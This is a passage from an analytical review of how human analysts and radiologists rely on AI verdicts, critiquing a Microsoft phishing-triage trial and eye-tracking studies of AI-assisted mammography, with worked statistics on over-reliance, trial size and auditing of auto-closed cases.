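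The same reasoning works in reverse for phishing. A security team normally investigates emails that analysts call malicious and does not recheck those they close. If the team randomly chooses which emails come with a verdict, and analysts find two more confirmed attacks per 100 emails with verdicts than without, they must have missed two fewer. A company could therefore estimate the agent's effect on missed attacks in live work without finding them.

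### Time and evidence opened

Rubber-stamping means approving a verdict without examining the case, but all the measures so far are based only on analysts' answers. Logs of what analysts do before they approve a verdict measure examination more directly. An analyst who confirms a verdict four seconds after it appears, without opening a file, has not examined the email, even if the verdict was right.

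A very short time on the page or an unopened file suggests that an analyst did not check the agent's verdict, but a minute on the page may have been spent on a phone call, and an opened file may go unread. Short times can also be justified, since some scams are obvious from the subject line. Times are more informative when the trial compares them with a control group's times on the same email. If people need 90 seconds to reach a reliable verdict without the agent and those with it take ten seconds, the second group is probably relying on the agent.

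The log also has to record use of the agent's reasons separately from use of the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more often (r = 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. These correlations do not prove that opening evidence makes anyone more critical. But a single count of both kinds of reading could rise because people read more of the agent's case and less of the email. In Bono's trial, the agent's reasons were in the same folder as the screenshots and link lists, so a record of opening the folder would not distinguish reading the reasons from reading the evidence.

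### What a rational analyst would do

Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If an agent is right 19 times out of 20 and an email looks ordinary, accepting the agent's verdict is the best decision available, even if the verdict turns out to be wrong. To show that people over-relied on the agent in a stronger sense than following wrong advice, a trial needs a standard based on what they could have known.

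Guo and colleagues use decision theory to build a benchmark. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, then compare it with the share that a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. They divide any shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

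Suppose an analyst and an agent disagree on 20 emails. On ten of them, the available evidence gives the agent a 90% chance of being right, and on the other ten a 30% chance. A rational analyst follows the agent on the first ten only and expects 9 + 7 = 16 right answers. Always following the agent gives 12 on average. An analyst who follows the agent on 14 emails chosen without regard to the evidence averages 10.8, while the best possible average from following it 14 times is 14.4. Reliance loss is therefore 16 − 14.4 = 1.6 answers, and discrimination loss is 14.4 − 10.8 = 3.6. Telling this analyst to trust the agent less would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain that rational use offers over the better of the AI and the human alone, which here is four answers.

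The distinction mattered when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others that used questions from an American law school admission test. Bansal's team had suggested that people over-relied on the AI when it explained its answers. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

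A rational standard is fair only if participants had the information to meet it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a rational person to work out the best answer. Bono's trial does better than most, because analysts with the agent learned how often each kind of verdict was correct.

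We can calculate the benchmark from his figures. If p is the probability that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earns 4p points on average and calling it harmless earns 1 − p. "Malicious" is the better answer when 4p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

After a "not malicious" verdict, p is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An analyst who finds further evidence should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is among malicious emails as among harmless ones. To lift the odds above 1 to 4, the ratio has to exceed 19/4, or 4.75. After a "malicious" verdict, p is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. To bring these odds below 1 to 4, the evidence has to be more than 16 times as common among harmless emails as among malicious ones.

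These thresholds are demanding. Take an analyst who, working alone, would judge 77% of malicious emails and 77% of harmless ones correctly, and assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each type. For the 25-email queues in the trial, the expected results are:

| Analyst | Misses an attack the agent cleared | Confirms the agent's false alarm | Expected points out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
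| Ignores the agent | 23% | 23% | 30.9 |
| Weighs verdict and evidence rationally | 61% | 86% | 35.9 |
| Copies the agent | 100% | 100% | 35.0 |

The rational analyst scores highest despite missing the agent's false negatives far more often than someone working alone. If people who see the agent's verdicts miss more errors than a control group, this shows that the verdicts changed their decisions, but not that they were careless. Scores also barely distinguish careful use from copying, because the two differ by less than one point in 40, even before any reward for speed.

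A trial can tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement by which errors analysts catch. A rational analyst still rejects a wrong verdict when the evidence against it is strong, whereas someone who rubber-stamps misses obvious and subtle attacks alike. The share of the control group that catches an attack unaided measures how obvious it is. If analysts with the agent miss even attacks that nearly everyone in the control group catches, they are probably accepting its verdicts without checking the evidence.

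The benchmark also depends on the four-to-one scoring. If the scoring penalised a missed attack 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, the cut-off would fall to 5%, and any evidence that favoured malice would justify overruling a "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who bring such priorities from their real jobs would seem too quick to suspect an attack when judged by the trial's rule.

All of this assumes that the analyst's evidence is independent of the agent's verdict among malicious emails and among harmless ones, which is rarely true for natural errors. Suppose a link to an unrelated domain appears in 50% of malicious emails and 10% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 5, just enough to overrule the agent. But the agent has also read the link and has already flagged most of the attacks that contain one. Among the emails it clears, the link might appear in 20% of the malicious ones and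 8% of the harmless ones. The ratio is then only 2.5, so the analyst should accept the agent's verdict.

Seeded errors come much closer to independence, because the experimenter reverses the verdict however strong the evidence is. This makes the calculation cleaner, but it can make reasonable analysts look over-reliant. Analysts who have learned that their tools fail mainly on hard cases will rightly discount the evidence they see, even on seeded errors, where it deserves full weight.

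### How many analysts a trial needs

To compare miss rates p₁ and p₂ in two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise in missed errors from 20% to 30%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 analysts per group, if each sees one seeded error. With groups of about 54, close to the size of Bono's, a trial has 80% power only if the rate rises from 20% to about 44%.

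Showing each analyst several errors reduces the number of analysts needed, but not in proportion, because someone who is careless with one error tends to be careless with the others. If each analyst sees m errors and the answers within a person correlate at ρ, the number needed per group is n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m, where n is the number needed when each analyst sees one error. With n = 290, five errors and a correlation of 0.2, that is 290 × 1.8 / 5, or about 105 analysts per group. Ten errors reduce it to about 81, and at this correlation it cannot fall below 58 however many errors each analyst sees.

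Seeding more errors also makes the agent look worse. In a queue of 25, one seeded error lowers an otherwise perfect agent's accuracy to 96%, and five lower it to 80%. Analysts who notice will trust it less than they would trust the real product, so the trial will understate over-reliance. In an extreme case, Schemmer and colleagues chose 16 hotel reviews so that their AI was wrong on half, although it was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general. To show five errors while keeping accuracy at 95%, an experimenter needs 100 emails, which would take nearly four hours at the pace of Bono's control group.

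The timing of errors also matters, because an analyst who catches one blatant error may guess the purpose of the trial or check everything more closely from then on. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Experimenters can vary the position of the errors and analyse each person's first error separately. They should also draw the errors from a large pool, since showing everyone the same five wrong verdicts would test only how analysts respond to those five.

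### Which groups to compare

A trial can separate the effects of an agent's queue order, verdicts and reasons by adding one feature at a time.

| Group | Queue order | Verdict shown | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Random | No | No |
| Order only | Agent's | No | No |
| Order and verdict | Agent's | Yes | No |
| Full agent | Agent's | Yes | Yes |

Comparing each row with the next gives the effect of adding the order, then the verdict, then the reasons. Bono's trial lacked only the "order and verdict" group. A trial with all four groups needs about 1,160 analysts if each sees one seeded error, or 420 if each sees five, to detect the 10-point difference between any two neighbouring groups. It would still measure the effect of verdicts only in a queue that the agent has sorted. That effect may differ in a random queue, where analysts cannot guess the agent's verdict from an email's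 position. Testing automatic closing requires a separate group that receives only the flagged emails.

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared bare verdicts with explained ones. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with a recommendation from a simple prediction model. One group saw only the recommendation. Two others also saw an analysis by the language model GPT-4 of how each fact might support the recommendation, presented either piece by piece or all at once. Neither format significantly improved accuracy. GPT-4's analysis justified the recommendation but did not describe how the prediction model had reached it, so the result is better evidence about persuasive text than about true explanations.

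*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four groups, which received advice either as one combined verdict or in parts, with or without explanations. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points for combined advice and 3.8 points for advice in parts. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Reporting only the share of appropriate decisions would have made it look as though explanations improved people's judgment.

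Some trials give one group meaningless explanations, to test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. In a hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Lai and Tan did this by highlighting words at random. People who saw the random highlighting accepted the AI's verdicts more often, and performed better, than people who saw only the verdict. The AI was much better than the people at this task, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores.

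Experimenters must also choose whether to randomise people or individual cases. If each analyst sees verdicts on some emails but not others, the trial can compare the same person's decisions with and without verdicts, so it needs fewer people. But habits formed on the emails with verdicts can carry over to the rest, and Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the result.

### Showing that an agent does no harm

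Companies usually want to report that their agent does not make analysts careless. As with recall in Bono's trial, finding no significant rise in missed errors is not enough to establish this. With 54 analysts per group, one seeded error per analyst and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, the 95% confidence interval still extends to a 15-percentage-point rise in missed errors.

A non-inferiority trial, designed to show "no worse", succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in miss rates is below a margin fixed beforehand. If the true miss rate is 20% in both groups and each analyst again sees one error, 80% power requires about 250 analysts per group for a margin of 10 points, 1,000 for 5 points and 2,800 for 3 points. Showing each analyst five errors, with the same correlation as before, would cut these numbers by nearly two thirds.

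The margin should be based on the consequences of a missed error. Suppose 12% of reported emails are malicious and the agent wrongly clears one attack in five. Among 1,000 emails, it then clears 24 attacks. If people review the cleared emails, a 5-percentage-point rise in the share of these errors they miss lets through 1.2 more attacks. A security team can decide whether the time saved is worth the extra attacks.

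The date on which the acceptable limit is set matters as much as its size, because someone who has already seen an interval that reaches 8 points can find reasons to accept 10.

Sloppiness also makes it easier to get a "no worse" result in a trial. If a fifth of the participants in both groups click at random, a true 10-point rise in missed errors shrinks to 8 points and may fall below the margin. Such carelessness makes it harder for a company to show a benefit in an ordinary trial, but it helps the company in a non-inferiority trial. The plan should therefore also specify in advance how to detect inattentive participants, using checks that do not depend on whether they caught the agent's errors.

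## Did the phishing analysts rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts in the Microsoft trial did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts but were "less diligent" about emails the agent had called harmless. He argues from this lower diligence that people need not review those emails at all. The trial rules out wholesale copying, but each analyst saw only one seeded false alarm, too few to rule out a fair amount of over-reliance on "malicious" verdicts. The analysts' greater trust in "not malicious" verdicts may also have been sensible, since the agent was usually right.

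### Agreement with and without the agent

Analysts in the Aware group saw the agent's verdicts, while those in the Control group did not. The trial compares how often each group gave the same answer as the agent.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware analysts agreed | Control analysts gave the same answer | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
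| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (seeded false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| Attack | Not malicious (seeded miss) | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

Neither of the 6-point differences is statistically significant. Aware analysts also spent longer on malicious emails, and Bono takes the two findings together to mean that they investigated the flagged emails for themselves. Some of them clearly did, because Aware analysts rejected 46% of the false alarms, whereas people who copied every verdict would have rejected none. They rejected only 12% of the correct flags, so they weren't rejecting flags at random.

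Partial rubber-stamping is harder to rule out. The two percentages for false alarms come from about 56 answers in one group and 52 in the other. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, and the trial could reliably detect only a rise in errors of about 27 points. This interval and the ones below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, without any adjustment for the analysts' experience. Control analysts judged these emails correctly 52% of the time, so a true rise of 25 points would mean that the agent had misled nearly half of the analysts who would otherwise have been right, compared with about one in nine for the published rise of 6 points.

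The result is also uncertain because all the seeded false alarms came from five harmless emails, and a different five might have given a different result. Control analysts called these five malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails, so they seem to have looked unusually suspicious.

The evidence that analysts trusted wrong "not malicious" verdicts is much stronger. The interval for the 29-point difference runs from about 12 to 46 points. Since 83% of Control analysts caught these attacks unaided, the agent misled roughly a third of the analysts who would otherwise have caught them, though the share could be as low as one in seven or as high as half.

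Only one of the two effects is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that they differ, or that analysts checked one kind of verdict and not the other. The gap between the effects is 23 points, with an interval from about −2 to +48. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. This calculation treats the answers to the two seeded errors as independent, although the same analysts gave both. An analyst who calls nearly everything malicious will accept the false alarm and catch the missed attack, and a few such analysts in each group would make the comparison less certain.

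The 21-point difference on ordinary harmless emails is probably better established than its p-value of 0.009 indicates. A test gives that value if it counts one harmless email per analyst, but each analyst judged 19. A test that used every answer would give a smaller p-value, unless each analyst gave the same answer to all 19.

### The order of the queue

Besides seeing the agent's verdicts, Aware analysts received the emails in a different order from Control analysts. They got the flagged emails first, so only one of their last 20 emails was an attack, while Control analysts met attacks at a rate of one in five throughout.

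People are worse at spotting rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. An Aware analyst in Microsoft's trial who had seen ten harmless emails in a row might therefore have relaxed even without the agent's verdicts.

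The Blind group's results could separate these explanations, because its analysts received items in the same order but without verdicts. If they missed, say, 30% of the seeded attacks, the order would account for 13 of the 29 points, and the verdicts and reasons for the other 16. Bono lists the comparison with the Blind group among the trial's primary measurements, but his table of agreement rates omits that group.

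### Were the analysts less diligent?

Bono's phrase "less diligent" is based partly on Aware analysts agreeing with the agent more often about harmless emails. But the agent was right about those emails, so the rise in agreement from 65% to 86% was a large improvement in accuracy. Analysts wrongly called 14% of the harmless emails malicious instead of 35%.

The analysts seem to have become more selective about which of the agent's verdicts to overrule. Their catches fell by about a third, from 83% to 54%, while their false alarms fell by 60%. Both would have fallen in the same proportion if the analysts had only stopped checking some of the cleared emails and judged the rest as Control analysts did. The estimate for catches is rough because each analyst saw only one seeded miss.

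Signal detection theory can describe this change because it separately measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence the person requires before acting (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026). Ability is measured as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves, one for the evidence in harmless emails and one for the evidence in attacks. On the published rates, this distance was about 1.3 for Control analysts and 1.2 for Aware analysts judging cleared emails. The evidence required to call an email malicious differed much more, and was about 0.8 standard deviations higher for Aware analysts. One would expect this from people who had just learned that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. It doesn't prove that they examined every email, since a mixture of careful and careless analysts could produce similar averages.

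The analysts may even have overruled the agent too often. Under the trial's scoring, overruling a "not malicious" verdict raises the expected score only if the evidence for doing so is more than 4.75 times as common in attacks as in harmless emails. Aware analysts overruled these verdicts on 54% of attacks and 14% of harmless emails, a ratio of 3.9. In an average queue, they gained 2.2 points by catching the seeded miss and lost 2.7 by overruling correct verdicts on harmless emails. They would have scored about half a point more per queue by accepting every "not malicious" verdict, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

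The analysts were far more sceptical of "malicious" verdicts than the scoring rewarded. Rejecting one improved the expected score only if the evidence was more than 16 times as common in harmless emails as in attacks. Aware analysts rejected 46% of the false alarms and 12% of the correct flags, a ratio of less than 4. These rejections gained them about half a point per queue and lost them 1.9. Across both kinds of verdict, they averaged about 33 points out of 40, compared with 29 for Control analysts and 35 for someone who copied every verdict.

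It is unclear why the analysts rejected so many flags. In a real job, a missed attack may do far more harm than four false alarms. Habits from that work would explain why they overruled "not malicious" verdicts, but should also have made them accept more flags. They knew that one flag in five was wrong and may have been looking for the wrong ones. Analysts at work can also be sceptical of flags. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven outright disagreements from a live SOC. In all seven, the analyst closed a case that the AI had called malicious, and only one was a clear AI error.

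Even where accepting a "not malicious" verdict was the best choice, doing so let some attacks through. The Aware analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared.

### Should people stop reviewing cleared emails?

Bono argues that having people review emails the agent has cleared offers minimal protection "because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway". He concludes that the resolve-benign protocol, which closes these emails automatically, strikes an "optimal balance" between productivity and protection. But Aware analysts caught just over half of the attacks the agent had missed. Bono says review takes significant time and attention, but he does not weigh this against the harm a missed attack could do.

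If 118 of 1,000 reported emails are attacks, close to the share in Microsoft's sample, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 118 emails, of which 94 are attacks. It clears the other 882, of which 24 are attacks. The table applies the trial's accuracy and reading times to the 882 cleared emails.

| Policy for cleared emails | Attacks recovered, out of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Hours of review |
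|---|---|---|---|
| Close automatically | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review with the agent's verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Review with no verdict shown | 20 | 300 | 35 |

When analysts see the agent's verdict, they miss about seven more attacks, but they raise 180 fewer false alarms and save nine hours. With the verdict shown, they spend about two hours reading and raise about nine false alarms for each attack they recover.

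Under the trial's four-to-one scoring, automatic closing does better than analyst review even if analysts' time is not counted, because the 13 recovered attacks add about 51 points and the false alarms subtract 120. Bono's recommendation therefore follows from his scoring rule. But he chose that rule for the experiment, and a company may give much more weight to a missed attack.

Suppose following up each false alarm takes half an hour and analysts' time costs $60 an hour. Automatic closing is then the cheapest policy if a missed attack costs less than about $400 on average (7 hours of analysts' time). Review with the verdict shown is cheapest between $400 and about $870 (14 hours), and review with no verdict is cheapest above that. Most phishing emails cause no loss, so these amounts are averages over many missed attacks. A 1-in-250 chance of losing $100,000 is enough to bring the average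 to $400. A bank whose staff approve large transfers by email might well be above $870, while a small firm with little to steal might be below $400.

The estimates for both kinds of review are probably too optimistic:

- The agent's real mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than the seeded ones.
- Attacks make up only 2.7% of the cleared emails in this example, compared with 20% of the Control group's queue. If the prevalence effect applies, people reading nothing but cleared emails would catch fewer than 83% of the attacks, even without seeing a verdict.
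- Analysts in the trial received the evidence ready-made and needed about two minutes per email. At the 25 minutes that Microsoft gives for ordinary manual review, 882 emails would take about 370 hours, or 29 hours for each attack recovered with the verdict shown.

All three points favour automatic closing, and a more accurate agent would strengthen the case for it. With a recall of 95%, the agent would miss only about six of the 118 attacks. Analysts who saw its verdicts would recover about three of those six, spending more than eight hours for each one they recovered.

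If analysts agree with the agent because they see its verdict, a company can also respond by hiding the verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that giving people AI advice worked less well than having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person settling any disagreement. Under this scheme, one analyst would read all 882 cleared emails without the verdict, and a second would judge the 320 or so that the first called malicious. If the two analysts made independent errors at the Control group's rates, they would recover about 16 attacks and raise about 105 false alarms. Both figures are better than for review with the verdict shown, but the work would take 48 hours instead of 26. Two analysts would probably misjudge the same confusing newsletters, so the real gain would be smaller.

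### Checking a sample of closed cases

A company that automatically closes the emails its agent clears loses its main way of finding out how many attacks the agent misses. If attackers discovered a style of email that the agent reliably cleared, analysts who read only flagged emails would never see it. Reviewing a random fraction of the closed emails would reveal the problem with much less work than reviewing them all.

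Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test software that searches patient records for a rare condition. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose checking every record the software flags and a simple random sample of the rest. Translated to email, the calculation is

estimated missed attacks = attacks found in the sample × (closed emails / sampled emails)

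estimated recall = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + estimated missed attacks).

If a security team samples 150 of the 882 closed emails and finds four attacks, it estimates that the agent missed about 24 attacks (4 × 882/150). The agent also has 94 confirmed flags, so its estimated recall is 80%. The method of Tang and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 91%, which is too wide to tell whether the agent is good enough. After ten batches with the same results, the interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

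These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. Analysts as accurate as the Control group would find about three attacks in the sample and wrongly call about 51 harmless emails malicious. If the team accepted those answers, it would estimate that the agent had missed about 320 attacks instead of 24. Experts would therefore have to check at least the emails that the first reviewers call malicious, as they did for the 93 emails in Microsoft's sample. The sample would also directly catch only about four of the 24 missed attacks. Its main value is that the team can resume full review, or correct the agent, if recall is low.

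According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can check the agent's work by filtering for the cases it has handled and inspecting the steps behind each verdict. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a system in use at the security provider InfoGuard that randomly selects AI-assisted cases for checking every week and picks critical ones more often. The account comes from a company selling security services, and it gives no error rates.

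Sampling some groups more heavily can make the estimate more precise, but only if those groups contain more of the mistakes. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, checking more of the higher-risk records helped when the missed cases were concentrated in particular risk groups and did little when the risk scores predicted poorly. A security team could start with an even random sample, then shift its checks towards the kinds of email in which it finds misses.

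Each type of alert also needs its own sample, because the agent's recall on phishing emails is weak evidence of how often it misses a stolen password or an intruder in a cloud server. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that its Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security product.

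## Do AI verdicts change where analysts spend their attention?

In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than analysts without them. Bono concludes that they "strategically reallocate their time to focus on high-risk items", and he counts the extra time as evidence against rubber-stamping. But the analysts with verdicts saw most of their malicious emails at the very start of the task, when people tend to be slowest. Based on the trial's figures, this timing seems to explain the extra time better than the verdicts do.

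### Minutes per email

| | Aware | Control | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 2.8 | 1.9 | +53% | 0.006 |
| Harmless email | 1.8 | 2.4 | −24% | 0.126 |
| Whole queue | 50.5 | 56.9 | −11% | 0.471 |

(Bono's percentages presumably come from unrounded times, since 2.8 is only 47% more than 1.9.)

These times are in minutes, despite the label in Bono's table, because two seconds is too short to open a folder and read the evidence. For five malicious and 20 harmless emails, the times add up to 50.0 minutes in the Aware group (5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8) and 57.5 in the Control group (5 × 1.9 + 20 × 2.4), which match the bottom row to within rounding.

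Aware analysts spent about 28% of their time on malicious emails, compared with 17% for Control analysts. They spent four or five minutes more than Control analysts on the five malicious emails in a queue and about 12 minutes less on the 20 harmless ones, but the 12-minute difference is not statistically significant.

### A slow start

Because of how the queues were ordered, Aware analysts encountered four of their five attacks in the first five emails, while Control analysts encountered only one on average.

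People new to a task need time to learn where the evidence is and how the interface works. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) found that the radiologists became faster as they got used to the interface, with no sign that the quality of their diagnoses changed. Bono does not describe any practice emails before the queue began.

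Suppose the agent's verdicts don't affect analysts' speed, and a malicious email takes 3.1 minutes if it is among the first five and 1.6 minutes if it comes later. Suppose also that a harmless email takes half a minute longer in either position. In random order, malicious emails would then average 1.9 minutes and harmless ones 2.4, which match the Control group's averages. In the Aware group's order, four of the five malicious emails are among the first five, so malicious emails would average (4 × 3.1 + 1.6) / 5 = 2.8 minutes, the same as in the trial. Harmless emails would average 2.2 minutes, but the Aware analysts took 1.8.

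The example shows that if early emails take about twice as long as later ones, a slow start could account for all of the extra time on attacks and over a third of the time saved on harmless emails. The rest of that saving might come from the verdicts, the rarity of attacks late in the queue, or chance.

Bono's data would allow a partial check. The 52 Control analysts judged 260 malicious emails in total, and about 52 of those should have fallen in the first five positions. If Control analysts also needed around three minutes for these early malicious emails, the verdicts explain little of the difference.

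### How long the Blind group probably took

The Blind group's times would be a better check because its emails came in the same order as the Aware group's. Bono writes that he calculated times for each group and each combination of the agent's verdict and the truth, but he does not publish the Blind group's. Readers can estimate them from his split of the productivity gain.

That split implies a productivity factor of about 5.6 for the Blind group, or one attack found every 4.3 minutes. Analysts who catch 82% of flagged attacks, as the Control group did, would reach that rate by spending 0.82 × 4.3 = 3.5 minutes on each flagged attack. The Aware group's factor of 6.5 implies about 3.3 minutes.

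By this estimate, analysts who had never heard of the agent spent nearly twice the Control group's average of 1.9 minutes on a flagged attack. The extra time is therefore more likely to come from the order of the queue than from the verdicts, which may even have saved a few seconds.

The estimate assumes that Bono's percentages refer to the gain over the Control group and that Blind analysts were as accurate as Control analysts. It is not very sensitive to the second assumption. Blind analysts spent about 3.0 minutes on each flagged attack if they caught 70% of them, and about 3.8 minutes if they caught 88%. Their time would have been as short as 1.9 minutes only if they had caught just 44%.

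Bono's figures for a queue with 20% malicious emails give another estimate of the time spent on a flagged attack, at 3.2 minutes for the Blind group and 3.1 for the Aware group. This time should not depend on how common attacks are, so the gap between these estimates and the earlier ones shows how rough the method is. Both sets still put the Blind group close to the Aware group and far above the Control group.

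The order of the emails may have had effects besides inexperience. Four of the first five emails were attacks, which could have startled Blind analysts into being more careful than they would have been with a mixed queue.

### How automation draws attention away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, joins two mostly separate lines of research, one on complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, and the other on automation bias in people who receive advice. The review explains both partly through attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so they neglect whatever the machine seems to be handling.

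If this account holds for phishing, analysts should spend less time on emails the agent has cleared, open fewer files and look less at evidence the agent doesn't cite. The effect should grow when they have other urgent work. Bono's analysts saw one email at a time and had no second task, although the pay scheme rewarded speed. Analysts in a busy SOC might therefore neglect cleared emails more than his did.

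Analysts' attention can also lapse while they are looking at the evidence. The time they spend on it and where they look would then stay normal while their errors rose. The same pattern would appear if they read everything carefully but demanded stronger evidence before overruling the agent, so measuring time or gaze cannot separate the two explanations.

### Where radiologists look

Several recent experiments have tracked people's eyes while they work with AI advice, and the clearest come from radiology. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports one in which 12 Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms (breast X-rays), half from women with cancer. They read the set first without AI, then with AI at least 52 days later. In the AI session, they saw a risk category when they opened each case and could click a button to mark the suspicious regions.

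Average reading time hardly changed, at 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it. But the radiologists distributed that time differently.

| AI's risk category | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.1 | 20.1 |
| Medium-high | 36.7 | 47.2 |

With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and stayed longer on regions that contained cancer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They were also better at telling cancers from other cases. This is much stronger evidence than Bono's that AI changes where analysts spend their attention. Practice may have sped up the second session, but it can't easily explain why the radiologists slowed down on medium-high-risk cases.

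The experiment could not show whether reading low-risk cases faster was safe, because the AI had rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk. Radiologists could have skipped every low-risk case without missing a cancer. To measure the risk of faster reading, an experiment needs some cancers that the AI has rated as low risk.

Records from daily practice are harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, found that radiologists using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. But it measured these times only in the group with AI, and mammograms tagged as normal are probably easier to read anyway. Gommers's experiment gives an idea of how much that matters, since radiologists spent 27 seconds longer on medium-high-risk cases than on low-risk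 ones with AI, and 12 seconds longer without it.

People using AI can spend less time even on the dangerous cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, radiologists with AI spent 18 seconds less per mammogram on cases without cancer and 11 seconds less on cases with it. Cases with cancer took up a larger share of their time than they did without AI.

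### Looking at a cancer and still missing it

Gommers also sorted the missed cancers by how long the radiologist had looked at them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the cancer | 21 | 10 |
| Looked for up to one second | 50 | 24 |
| Looked for longer than one second | 94 | 81 |
| All missed cancers | 165 | 115 |

(The counts come from Gommers's percentages and add up the misses of all 12 radiologists.)

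In both sessions, most misses happened after the radiologist had looked at the cancer for more than a second. Equivalent misses in a phishing trial would look like proper examinations if the trial logged only whether analysts opened the right file.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a University of Nottingham study of how ten readers performed when the AI missed a cancer. On these cases, the readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) with AI than without it, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47, and the fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues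 from the same group, describes ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience.

The readers looked only slightly less, which seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in detection. They may have seen much the same evidence but judged it less suspicious because the AI had not marked it. However, averages over a whole case could hide a larger drop in how much they looked at the cancer itself, and the order of the rounds may have affected the results, since the unaided round always came first.

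Gommers's second experiment avoided that weakness by randomising the order of the sessions. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, chosen to include unusually many AI errors. On the 48 cases where the AI was wrong, the radiologists were less accurate with its support than without it. Reading times did not differ significantly, either across all cases (35 seconds per case with AI and 32 without) or on those where the AI was wrong. A hospital that monitored only reading times could not have detected that its radiologists were following the AI's mistakes.

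Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, report a small experiment in which people took longer with AI. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. On X-rays with a correctly placed box, they took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes and their gaze covered more of the lungs. As in Bono's trial, people had the AI when they were newest to the task, which could explain the extra time, although the radiologists had ten practice cases beforehand. They also looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes. Practice would have made them quicker to find it in the later session, without the boxes, so the boxes probably did guide their gaze.

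One of the three radiologists followed the AI, whether or not it had drawn a box, in 95% of cases. Twelve X-rays had a nodule but no box, and this radiologist found eight of those nodules without AI but only two with it. On X-rays with correct boxes, though, the radiologist took longer with AI (a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 4.4 without) and looked at more of the lungs. This is only one person and 12 X-rays, but it shows that someone can spend longer reading X-rays with AI and still follow it almost every time.

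### Rare targets

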